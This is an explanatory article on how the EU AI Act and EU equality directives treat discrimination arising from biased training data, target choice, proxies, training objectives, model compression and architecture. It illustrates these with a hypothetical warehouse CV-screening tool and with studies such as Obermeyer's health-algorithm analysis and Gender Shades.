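# The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and discrimination from biased training data

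## The Act and the legal meaning of discrimination

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation on the development, sale and use of AI systems. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are either AI for a use that the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or AI that acts as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The developer of a high-risk system must examine the data behind it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. According to the database europeansources.info, the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council of the European Union, which consists of national ministers, approved it on 21 May. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act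 with effect from 27 July 2026. It set the high-risk duties to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* web page that new rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular prediction. This makes it hard to tell, for example, whether a system put a job applicant at an unfair disadvantage.

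### How a CV-screening tool learns

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that infer, which excludes programs that only follow rules a person wrote, such as "reject any applicant without a driving licence". Most systems that infer rely on machine learning, in which software derives the rule from examples. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis from the University of Vienna, adopts a definition of machine learning as an "automated process of discovering correlations" in a dataset, often to predict something.

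In a hypothetical example, a software company builds a tool to rank job applications for a chain of warehouses. The chain provides 10,000 applications from past years, and the company turns each one into a row of numbers: years of experience, number of previous jobs, and 1 or 0 for a forklift certificate. Each row also has a label, the answer that the model treats as correct, which is 1 if the chain hired the applicant and 0 if it did not. The chain wants to know who would do the job well, but the data doesn't include that, so the past hiring decision serves as the target variable, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict.

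A simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values describe the applicant, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. At first the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are poor. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone whom the chain hired. The label is 1, so the prediction is 0.7 too low. The training program changes each weight in proportion to that gap times the applicant's value for that item. If the applicant had a forklift certificate, the weight on certificates goes up. After many passes through the archive, the weights settle at values that reproduce the past decisions about as closely as a model of this kind can. The tool then scores new applicants with the same formula. No one specified that certificates matter, and the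 same arithmetic would put weight on a postcode if the chain's past hires came mostly from certain districts.

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that article of the Act, distinguish the data by the job they do:

- Training data fit the learnable parameters, in this case the weights.
- Validation data help the developer to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that the fitting leaves alone, such as the number of passes. They guard against overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.
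- Testing data provide an independent check of performance before the system goes on the market.

The company might use 7,000 applications for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, but all of them come from the same archive. A tool that matches 90% of the test labels can predict the chain's past decisions. That accuracy is no evidence that those decisions were sound or lawful.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

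Equality law determines whether they were lawful. It is older than the Act and applies to decisions by both people and software. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, contains the two most important definitions.

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A landlord who turns away a Roma couple and then lets the flat to another couple with the same income discriminates directly. The directive also covers how another person "would be treated in a comparable situation", so the Roma couple could complain even if nobody else had applied. Meding (2025) stresses in *It's complicated* that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent.

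An "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" is unlawful indirect discrimination if it would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. To be justified, it must pursue a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary.

In *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, a lecture for legal practitioners, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) applies the European test to an American case of prices that varied by postcode. The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same course, depending on the customer's postcode. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that Asians were almost twice as likely as other customers to get a higher price. A postcode is neutral on its face, which meets the first element of the test, and the pricing disadvantaged an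 ethnic group, which meets the second. On justification, Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim, but proportionality would depend on the product (groceries or caviar) and the size of the price difference (25% or 1%). He concludes that "it depends", and counts this vagueness among the law's weak points.

The postcode here is a proxy, a seemingly neutral variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are the traits on which EU law forbids discrimination.

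Whether discrimination is direct or indirect affects which defences a company can use. A company can defend an indirect disadvantage by justifying its rule. For direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, the directive allows only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement or measures that compensate a disadvantaged group.

### Which traits, and in which areas of life

*Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2006) use the same definitions almost word for word. Directive 79/7/EEC, on state social security, and Directive 2004/113/EC, on goods and services, concern only sex discrimination. The five laws protect different traits in different settings.

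| Directive | Protected characteristics | Areas of life |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43/EC | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, vocational training, education, social security, healthcare, social advantages, goods and services, housing |
| 2000/78/EC | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| 2006/54/EC | Sex | Work, pay, vocational training, occupational pensions and similar schemes |
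| 79/7/EEC | Sex | State social security |
| 2004/113/EC | Sex | Goods and services, but not education, media content or advertising |

Recruitment is the best-covered area because every trait in the table is protected there, although Directive 2000/78/EC lets member states permit differences of treatment by age that are objectively and reasonably justified. Protection has large gaps elsewhere. For example, Directive 2000/43/EC would apply if a health insurer's pricing model put an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, but none of the five directives would apply if the model did the same to disabled or gay customers. National law may fill such gaps, because the directives set only minimum requirements.

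The Commission proposed a directive in 2008 to extend protection from discrimination on grounds of religion, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond work. In January 2026 the Academy of European Law, a training body for lawyers, still listed the directive under "Proposals" in its collection of EU equality law (ERA, 2026). Such laws need every national government in the Council to agree.

Nationality is another gap, because both directives of 2000 exclude differences of treatment based on it. Deman describes how the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system in 2013 to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch citizens higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. To challenge the use of nationality under Directive 2000/43/EC, a family would have to connect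 it to ethnic origin, for instance by showing that it put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage.

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is much wider. It prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, which are all the traits in the table plus colour, social origin, genetic features, language, political opinion, property, birth and belonging to a national minority. The words "such as" mean that these are only examples, although Meding concludes that no other attributes count. The Charter also has no list of areas like the one in the table.

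The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. How far it applies between private parties, such as an employer and an applicant, is debated. Meding notes that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that it can apply between them where a directive gives expression to the general principle of non-discrimination. In practice, a rejected applicant will usually rely on the national law that implements one of the directives. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many equality statutes do not protect poor people, so someone whom a system marks down for being poor may have nothing to rely on.

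In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council describe the data duty as covering biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that Union law prohibits. The last category depends on the laws described above, so the gaps in those laws carry over into the Act.

### A law about products

The equality directives give a person a claim against whoever discriminated, while the Act regulates the product at an earlier stage. It follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety. Meding notes that this framework also applies to medical devices and children's toys. Under it, the legislator sets requirements, the manufacturer checks the product against them before selling it, and public authorities police the market afterwards.

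Under the Act, the provider has the manufacturer's role. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example above, the software company is the provider and the warehouse chain is the deployer. If the chain built the tool for itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

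Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which determines whether it meets the Act's requirements. For a recruitment tool, the provider does this itself, without an outside certifier, and then affixes the CE marking to indicate conformity. The applicants the tool will rank have no part in the procedure.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The European Parliament and Council argue in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, that some member states were already considering their own AI rules and that diverging rules would fragment the market. A few provisions on AI in law enforcement rest on a separate treaty article on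 personal data. The Racial Equality Directive, by contrast, rests on a treaty power to combat discrimination.

The Act's first recital nevertheless states two purposes, to improve the functioning of the market and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter, including non-discrimination. Meding calls the Act a mix of product-safety regulation and fundamental-rights protection, while Deman argues that it is best understood as a product-safety law, suited to regulating bias but not to preventing discrimination. The 2026 amendment lends Deman's view some support, because in it the European Parliament and Council list bias alongside poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as a risk inherent to AI systems.

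The Act does not affect practices that non-discrimination law already prohibits, according to the official wording on the European Commission's *Recital 45* page. A screening tool may therefore bear a CE marking and still produce unlawful discrimination.

### Bias without discrimination, and the reverse

The Act requires providers to look for biases but, as Meding notes, does not define the word. Meding and Deman both rely on a 2021 Commission document, which describes bias as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". In what follows, bias means a systematic error or imbalance, in data or in a system's outputs, that disadvantages a group. This is a technical notion, and an engineer without legal knowledge can look for bias by comparing scores or error rates across groups.

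To find discrimination, a court must decide that someone suffered worse treatment or a disadvantage in connection with a protected characteristic, and that no lawful justification applies. Statistics may be evidence of indirect discrimination where national rules allow it, but the court must still judge the aim of the practice and whether there was a less harmful way to achieve it.

Deman describes algorithmic discrimination as the legal outcome that algorithmic bias produces. Discrimination often does result from bias, but the warehouse tool shows that each can occur without the other. Suppose the archive contains very few graduates of one small training college, and the model consistently scores them too low. This is bias, because a systematic error disadvantages a group. But the graduates have no discrimination claim if attendance at the college has no connection with ethnic origin, sex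 or another protected characteristic. Even a gap between protected groups can be lawful. If fewer women than men hold a forklift certificate, a tool that rewards the certificate will give women lower scores on average, but a court may find the criterion justified for a forklift-driving job.

Even if the company corrects the error about the college and the tool scores every group equally well, a recruiter at the chain could still remove everyone with an Arabic-sounding name from the finished ranking. This would be direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, and the provider could not have found it by examining the training data.

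## Bias from data and target choice, 1988 to 2019

### The St George's admissions program

Discrimination by people can also pass into software. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a program that chose which applicants to interview at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a staff member, wrote it to reduce the work of selection and make the choices more consistent. Franglen analysed how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

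The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this in December 1986 to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could investigate breaches of Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

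They stress that the program reflected existing bias and added none. The panel's gradings served as labels do in machine learning, although Franglen did the fitting by hand. Anyone who checked the program against those gradings would have counted the discrimination as accuracy. Later evidence suggests that selection by people was similarly biased across the country. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to study medicine in the UK in 1990, found that ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to gain a place, even after accounting for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin itself.

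About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, a higher share than at many other medical schools. At Westminster Medical School the figure was 5%. These figures mean little without the share of minorities among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the application form did not ask about racial origin. The commission therefore recommended adding that question.

Friedman and Nissenbaum placed cases like this in a wider scheme in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which drew on 17 systems. They distinguished three categories:

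- Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. The St George's program fits here.
- Technical bias comes from technical constraints or errors, such as a faulty random number generator that favours names at the end of a list.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, often because society has changed. One example was the American system for matching medical graduates with hospital posts. It dated from a time when few women studied medicine, and it later put couples who wanted posts near each other at a disadvantage.

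The scheme predates the wide use of machine learning in hiring and lending, and it gives little detail on how pre-existing bias gets from an institution's records into a model.

### Choosing what to predict

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) supplied much of that detail. "Disparate impact" is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The paper explains how each step of data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large datasets, can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission a shorter version.

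The process starts with the target variable. In a 2014 draft of the article, Barocas and Selbst list higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure as possible definitions of a "good" employee. Any of these could be a reasonable choice, but they can affect groups differently. Suppose the warehouse chain from the earlier example defines a good worker as one who stays for two years, and women have tended to leave sooner because the night shifts clash with childcare. A model that predicts tenure will score women lower, while one that predicts orders packed per hour may not. Annual performance reviews bring in any inconsistency or prejudice the reviewers had, even though they look like a more rounded target. Barocas and Selbst conclude that designers have to consider the likely effect on protected groups when they define the target, because that effect is hard to avoid later.

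Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of a badly chosen target in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as additional appointments and specialist nurses. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

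At a large teaching hospital, the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore got the same score as a healthier white patient. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the proportion of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

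The researchers then trained new models on different targets, keeping the rest of the method the same. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the gap. The manufacturer found the same problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, which suggests it was not specific to one hospital. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

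Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with hospitals, insurers and technology companies to examine other health-care algorithms. Their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) reported widespread mismatches between what the algorithms were built to predict and what their users wanted to know.

### Labels and samples

A model with a sensible target can still discriminate if its training labels are wrong. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may mark down women and Black applicants. The same can happen to disabled people if managers have undervalued disabled employees who performed as well as their colleagues. Testing the model against labels from the same source will not reveal the problem, as at St George's.

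Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental recruitment tool using ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool.

Labels can also come from users' present behaviour. The 2014 draft discusses a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. The advertisers had not targeted those names. Sweeney suggested that Google favoured the advertisements people clicked on most, so each click acted as a label that reflected the user's prejudice. This remained a hypothesis because Google had not fully disclosed how it ranked advertisements.

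Even accurate labels can mislead if the sample leaves people out. Barocas and Selbst cite Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in Boston drivers' phones to detect potholes. Fewer people in poorer districts had smartphones, so the city would have received fewer reports from there, however bad the roads were. An employer's records can have similar gaps because of past discrimination, narrow recruitment or unequal internet access.

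Under-representation matters most when the signs of ability differ between groups. Suppose 140 of the 7,000 applications in the warehouse tool's training data come from people over 55, and the best workers among them learned the job in the army and hold no certificates. Training adjusts the tool's weights to make the total error small. Weights that suit the other 6,860 applicants but misjudge these 140 will still give a small total error, because the older applicants are only 2% of the examples.

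Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of this kind of gap, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. In two photo collections that researchers already used for testing, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labeled them by sex and skin type.

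The programs' overall accuracy of about 88% to 94% hid large differences between groups. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men (2017) | Error, darker-skinned women (2017) | Error, darker-skinned women (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
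| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original study had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%.

*Gender Shades* could not prove that training data caused the errors, because the companies did not publish their data. But the rapid improvement shows that the gap was avoidable. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, among other changes, and in 2022 it announced it would withdraw the gender classification feature.

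In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photos show the same person. Many algorithms wrongly matched photos of different people far more often when the people were African or East Asian than when they were Eastern European. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates of false matches for East Asian faces. Differences in training data could explain this pattern, but the institute did not have the training data and did not establish the cause.

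### Missing detail and proxies

The next step is feature selection, the choice of which facts about each person to give the model. Barocas and Selbst are mainly concerned that the available facts may describe some groups less well than others. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about job skills. If members of a protected group attend prestigious universities less often, employers who rely on reputation will overlook more of the group's able candidates. More detailed information, such as work samples, could help, but it may be expensive, while a university's name costs the employer nothing. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether the extra cost can justify assessing a group less accurately.

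A feature can also be informative and still cause trouble because it is a proxy. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the warehouse chain. Of these, 200 belong to an ethnic minority, and the applicants live in the following places:

| | District X | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other applicants | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All applicants | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

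A rule that rejects everyone from district X rejects 160 of the 200 minority applicants (80%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%). This can happen even if the model has no data on ethnicity, because district is correlated with it. In X, 67% of applicants belong to the minority, compared with about 5% elsewhere.

Such a rule can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose recruiters used to hire 10% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, and paid no attention to where they lived. If past applicants had the same pattern of addresses, the archive would show these hiring rates:

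District X: (0.10 × 160 + 0.50 × 80) / 240 = 56 / 240 ≈ 23%

Elsewhere: (0.10 × 40 + 0.50 × 720) / 760 = 364 / 760 ≈ 48%

A model that uses district but not ethnicity as an input will give X a negative weight, because that better reproduces the past decisions. If it has no other information and the cut-off is between 23% and 48%, it rejects everyone from X. District is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, so the model also rejects 80 people who do not belong to the minority and accepts 40 who do.

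Deleting the district may not solve the problem, because the applicant's school, previous employer or travel time might carry much of the same information, and several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) warn that in a large enough dataset it may be impossible to identify and exclude every feature that correlates with a sensitive trait. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz argue that if developers remove the obvious proxies, the trained model will use less intuitive ones. In *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Kgomosotho (2025) suggests that typing speed, music preferences and the apps on a person's phone may indicate age, income or cultural background.

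In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone proposes altering the training data instead of withholding parts of it. In the example, the company could correct the hiring labels so that they no longer depended on ethnicity. To do so, it would need to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity, which it had kept out of the model.

Removing a proxy can also remove useful information. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, an American company that predicted which employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because, given residential segregation, distance could also correlate strongly with race. Other companies kept it. In his slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas notes that there is no obvious point at which a correlation with a protected trait becomes worrying, or at which a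 feature becomes relevant enough to use anyway. Whether using a proxy is direct or indirect discrimination is a separate legal question.

Barocas and Selbst end their account with masking, the use of data mining to hide deliberate discrimination. An employer could search for an innocent-looking variable that tracks ethnicity and base its hiring rule on it. They consider this technically possible but the lesser worry. Employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer has little reason to go to such lengths to hide it. Unintentional discrimination is likely to be much more common and easier to overlook.

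### Biased training and unequal ground truth

In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst also sort these problems by the quality of the resulting model. Bad labels and skewed samples produce models that are "not good enough". Proxies can cause harm because a model is "too good", meaning it accurately picks up real differences in how society distributes the qualities an employer wants.

The German legal scholar Philipp Hacker developed a similar distinction for EU law in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike restate it as "biased training" and "unequal ground truth". Biased training covers errors in building the model, including biased data and a poor choice of features or target. Unequal ground truth means that the quality the model predicts really is distributed unequally between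 groups.

District X could be a case of biased training or of unequal ground truth. In the calculation above, the hiring rate was low because recruiters were prejudiced, which is biased training. If the chain instead predicted tenure from accurate records, and people from X left sooner because the bus journey takes 90 minutes, the ground truth would be unequal. Both models would reject the same applicants, and no one could tell from the weights alone which explanation was correct.

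The remedies differ because only biased training involves a mistake about the applicants. To correct it, the company can replace the hiring decisions with evidence of how people performed, or ask new assessors to grade old applications with the names removed. Hacker says in *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, a summary of his article, that removing bias from training data generally makes predictions more accurate. But the company would have to measure this against corrected test data, because the better model would look worse when tested against the old hiring decisions.

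If people from X really leave sooner, cleaner data will still show the difference. Hacker notes that removing this kind of disparity makes predictions less accurate. The chain could stop using district as a predictor and accept more mistakes about tenure, or it could adjust the scores. It could also run a shuttle bus to address the cause, which changing the model would not do.

Hacker and colleagues offer a method for adjusting scores by degrees. It first constructs a common distribution that lies between those of the groups, and then moves each person towards the score at the same rank in that distribution:

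adjusted score = (1 − θ) × original score + θ × common score

The user sets θ between 0 and 1. Suppose two groups of equal size have median scores of 60 and 70, and the median of the common distribution is 65. If θ is 0, nothing changes. If θ is 0.5, the people at the two medians get 62.5 and 67.5, and if θ is 1, they both get 65. The order within each group stays the same, but the relative order of people from different groups can change. Hacker and colleagues would keep θ low where the scores are reliable and selection on merit is appropriate, and raise it where the scores may be biased or where basic resources are at stake. The method needs at least several hundred people in each group, and it cannot make meaningless scores useful.

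The law may also treat the two situations differently. Hacker and colleagues expect an organisation to struggle to justify a disadvantage caused by biased training, because it should bear reasonable costs to avoid the error. A disadvantage that reflects a real difference relevant to the decision is easier to justify. It is also riskier to correct, since moving people up a ranking because of a protected characteristic can infringe the rights of those who move down. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a preference must not be absolute and unconditional, and that selectors must assess each candidate individually.

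The two categories are harder to separate than this suggests. A real difference may result from earlier discrimination, such as housing segregation that left a minority in a district with poor transport. The classification also depends on what one takes the model to measure. In the hospital study, the difference in cost between Black and white patients was real, so someone who checked the algorithm only against medical bills would have seen unequal ground truth. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they also had the patients' health records.

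## Bias from model design and use, 2016 to 2026

Even if the warehouse chain had accurate labels, a sensible target and a fair sample of applicants, its software could still put a group at a disadvantage. This can happen when the supplier chooses a type of model, decides what training should minimise, tests the result or hands it over to recruiters.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use two imagined cases to explain why it matters which step in building a model causes the bias. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. A colleague's model rates few women as suitable for a laboratory job. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records contain the same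 prejudice as the old ones.

Suresh and Guttag trace harm to seven sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data describe the world accurately, but the world is unequal | Models that learn from news text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too few people from a group | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
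| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or is less accurate for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority districts more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things | General language tools misread tweets by young people in Chicago gangs, some of which quoted a local rapper |
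| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen the gaps between groups | A privacy technique weakens the influence of under-represented people on the model |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides errors | Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test photos |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it was not built to do | Courts used predictions of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

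Historical, representation and measurement bias largely overlap with the problems in Barocas and Selbst's account of data mining. Aggregation bias could affect the warehouse tool through the number of previous jobs. For most applicants, a long list of short jobs may be a sign that they leave quickly. For recent immigrants who found work through agencies, it may only reflect the length of agency contracts. A model that gives the number of jobs a single weight cannot be right about both groups. Separate weights would fit better, but the tool would then need data on each applicant's group, and it would give different scores to people with identical CVs.

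Deployment bias can appear even if the model works well. The supplier may have tested the tool as if it made the decision alone, but in practice a recruiter interprets the score and may trust it too readily.

### What training minimises

An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had only six sources. Suresh and Guttag later added learning bias, which they credit to the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Hooker argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Correcting the data requires a developer to know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable records of them for everyone. Developers rarely meet these conditions, according to *Bias in the Machine*, an AI ethics article that summarises the argument. Hooker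 thinks changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose that 90% of applicants belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and that the same data could produce either of two models:

| | Error rate, majority | Error rate, minority | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 25% | 6.1% |
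| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% |

The average error rate weights each group by its size, so for model A it is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% = 6.1%. Model B's average is 6.4%, so training for the lowest average selects A. Among 1,000 applicants, A makes 61 mistakes and B makes 64, but among the 100 minority applicants, A makes 25 mistakes and B makes 10.

This can happen even if every record is correct. One percentage point of error in the majority counts as much as nine points in the minority, so a small gain for the majority can outweigh a large loss for the minority. If training gave both groups equal weight, A would have an average error of 14.5% and B 8%, so training would produce B.

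A change in the data could have the same effect. If the error rates stayed the same, B would have the lower average error once the minority made up more than about 12% of the examples. Suresh and Guttag also note that a more balanced sample can help prevent learning bias. Data problems and design problems are therefore less distinct than the slogans on either side imply. The conflict may also disappear if the model is flexible enough, and the data plentiful enough, to fit both groups well.

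Hooker gives the length of training and the use of differential privacy as two other examples of design choices that can affect under-represented groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. If a pattern appears in only a few records, their combined influence may be too weak for the model to learn it.

### Compression

Developers often compress models to run them on phones or to reduce costs. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, while quantisation stores weights less precisely. Both can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

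Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained models to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men only 0.85%. When the researchers removed 95% of the weights, accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the models wrongly classified men as blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices performance on rare cases to preserve the average.

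The size of the effect depends on which errors one counts. The 49.54% is a relative increase, from 0.93% to about 1.4% of men without blond hair, and the rate for women remained higher. Overall error rose by about a quarter for both sexes, so a comparison by sex alone would not show the clearest difference, which was between men of different ages. Overall error rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men.

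Recent studies have turned to language models, which generate text. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compressed four models in several ways. One of their tests asks questions that the accompanying text leaves open, and measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype. A score of 0 is ideal. The results for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, show how little a general test can reveal:

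| Version of Llama 3.1 | General knowledge test | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 |
| AWQ method, 4-bit weights | 64.8% | 7.0 |
| AWQ method, 3-bit weights | 42.6% | 13.0 |
| SmoothQuant method, 4-bit weights | 47.5% | 2.3 |

The version compressed to 4 bits with AWQ scored slightly higher on knowledge than the original but relied on stereotypes almost twice as much. The version compressed with SmoothQuant relied on them less but scored much lower on knowledge. Across all tests, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that compression tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated answers, but could make the language less toxic.

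*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) addresses bias during compression. The standard GPTQ method stores a model's weights less precisely, choosing values that keep its internal calculations close to the original's. The modified method adds a penalty for bias, and the developer sets its strength. In tests on several recent models, this gave a significantly better balance between fairness and performance. A supplier that tests only the full model and then sells a compressed one has not tested the version its customers will use.

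### Architecture and equally accurate models

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, examined 29 architectures for face recognition. They took a gender-balanced subset of each of two large photo collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, and trained each architecture several times with different settings, for a total of 355 runs.

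A model succeeds if it places two photos of the same person closer together than photos of different people. For each photo, the researchers counted the photos of other people that the model wrongly placed closer than the other photo of the same person. They averaged these counts separately for men and women and used the difference between the two averages as the disparity.

Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. Picking the most accurate model is therefore a poor way to find one that treats men and women alike. Some architectures also gave quite different results when retrained from another random starting point.

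Developers usually choose an accurate architecture first and then try to reduce its bias. Dooley and colleagues instead used software to search 729 variants of one architecture, along with training settings, for models that were accurate and had low bias. On VGGFace2, the search found a model with an error rate of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the original architecture. They also tried an existing remedy on the original architecture, which randomly changes training labels in the group that the model recognises better. This raised its error to 5.87% and its disparity to 0.32.

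The remedy's effect varied widely even between similar models. For one of the new architectures trained on CelebA, it reduced disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised error from 3.25% to 5.20%. For another, it increased disparity from 1.96 to 4.50 and error from 3.22% to 12.42%.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures, which goes further than their evidence. Even with equal numbers of men and women, the photos of each may differ in other respects, such as lighting or make-up, so the data may still explain why there was a disparity at all. But every architecture learned from the same photos in each collection, so the data cannot explain why some had a much larger disparity than others. They also warn that their results may not hold for other datasets or fairness measures.

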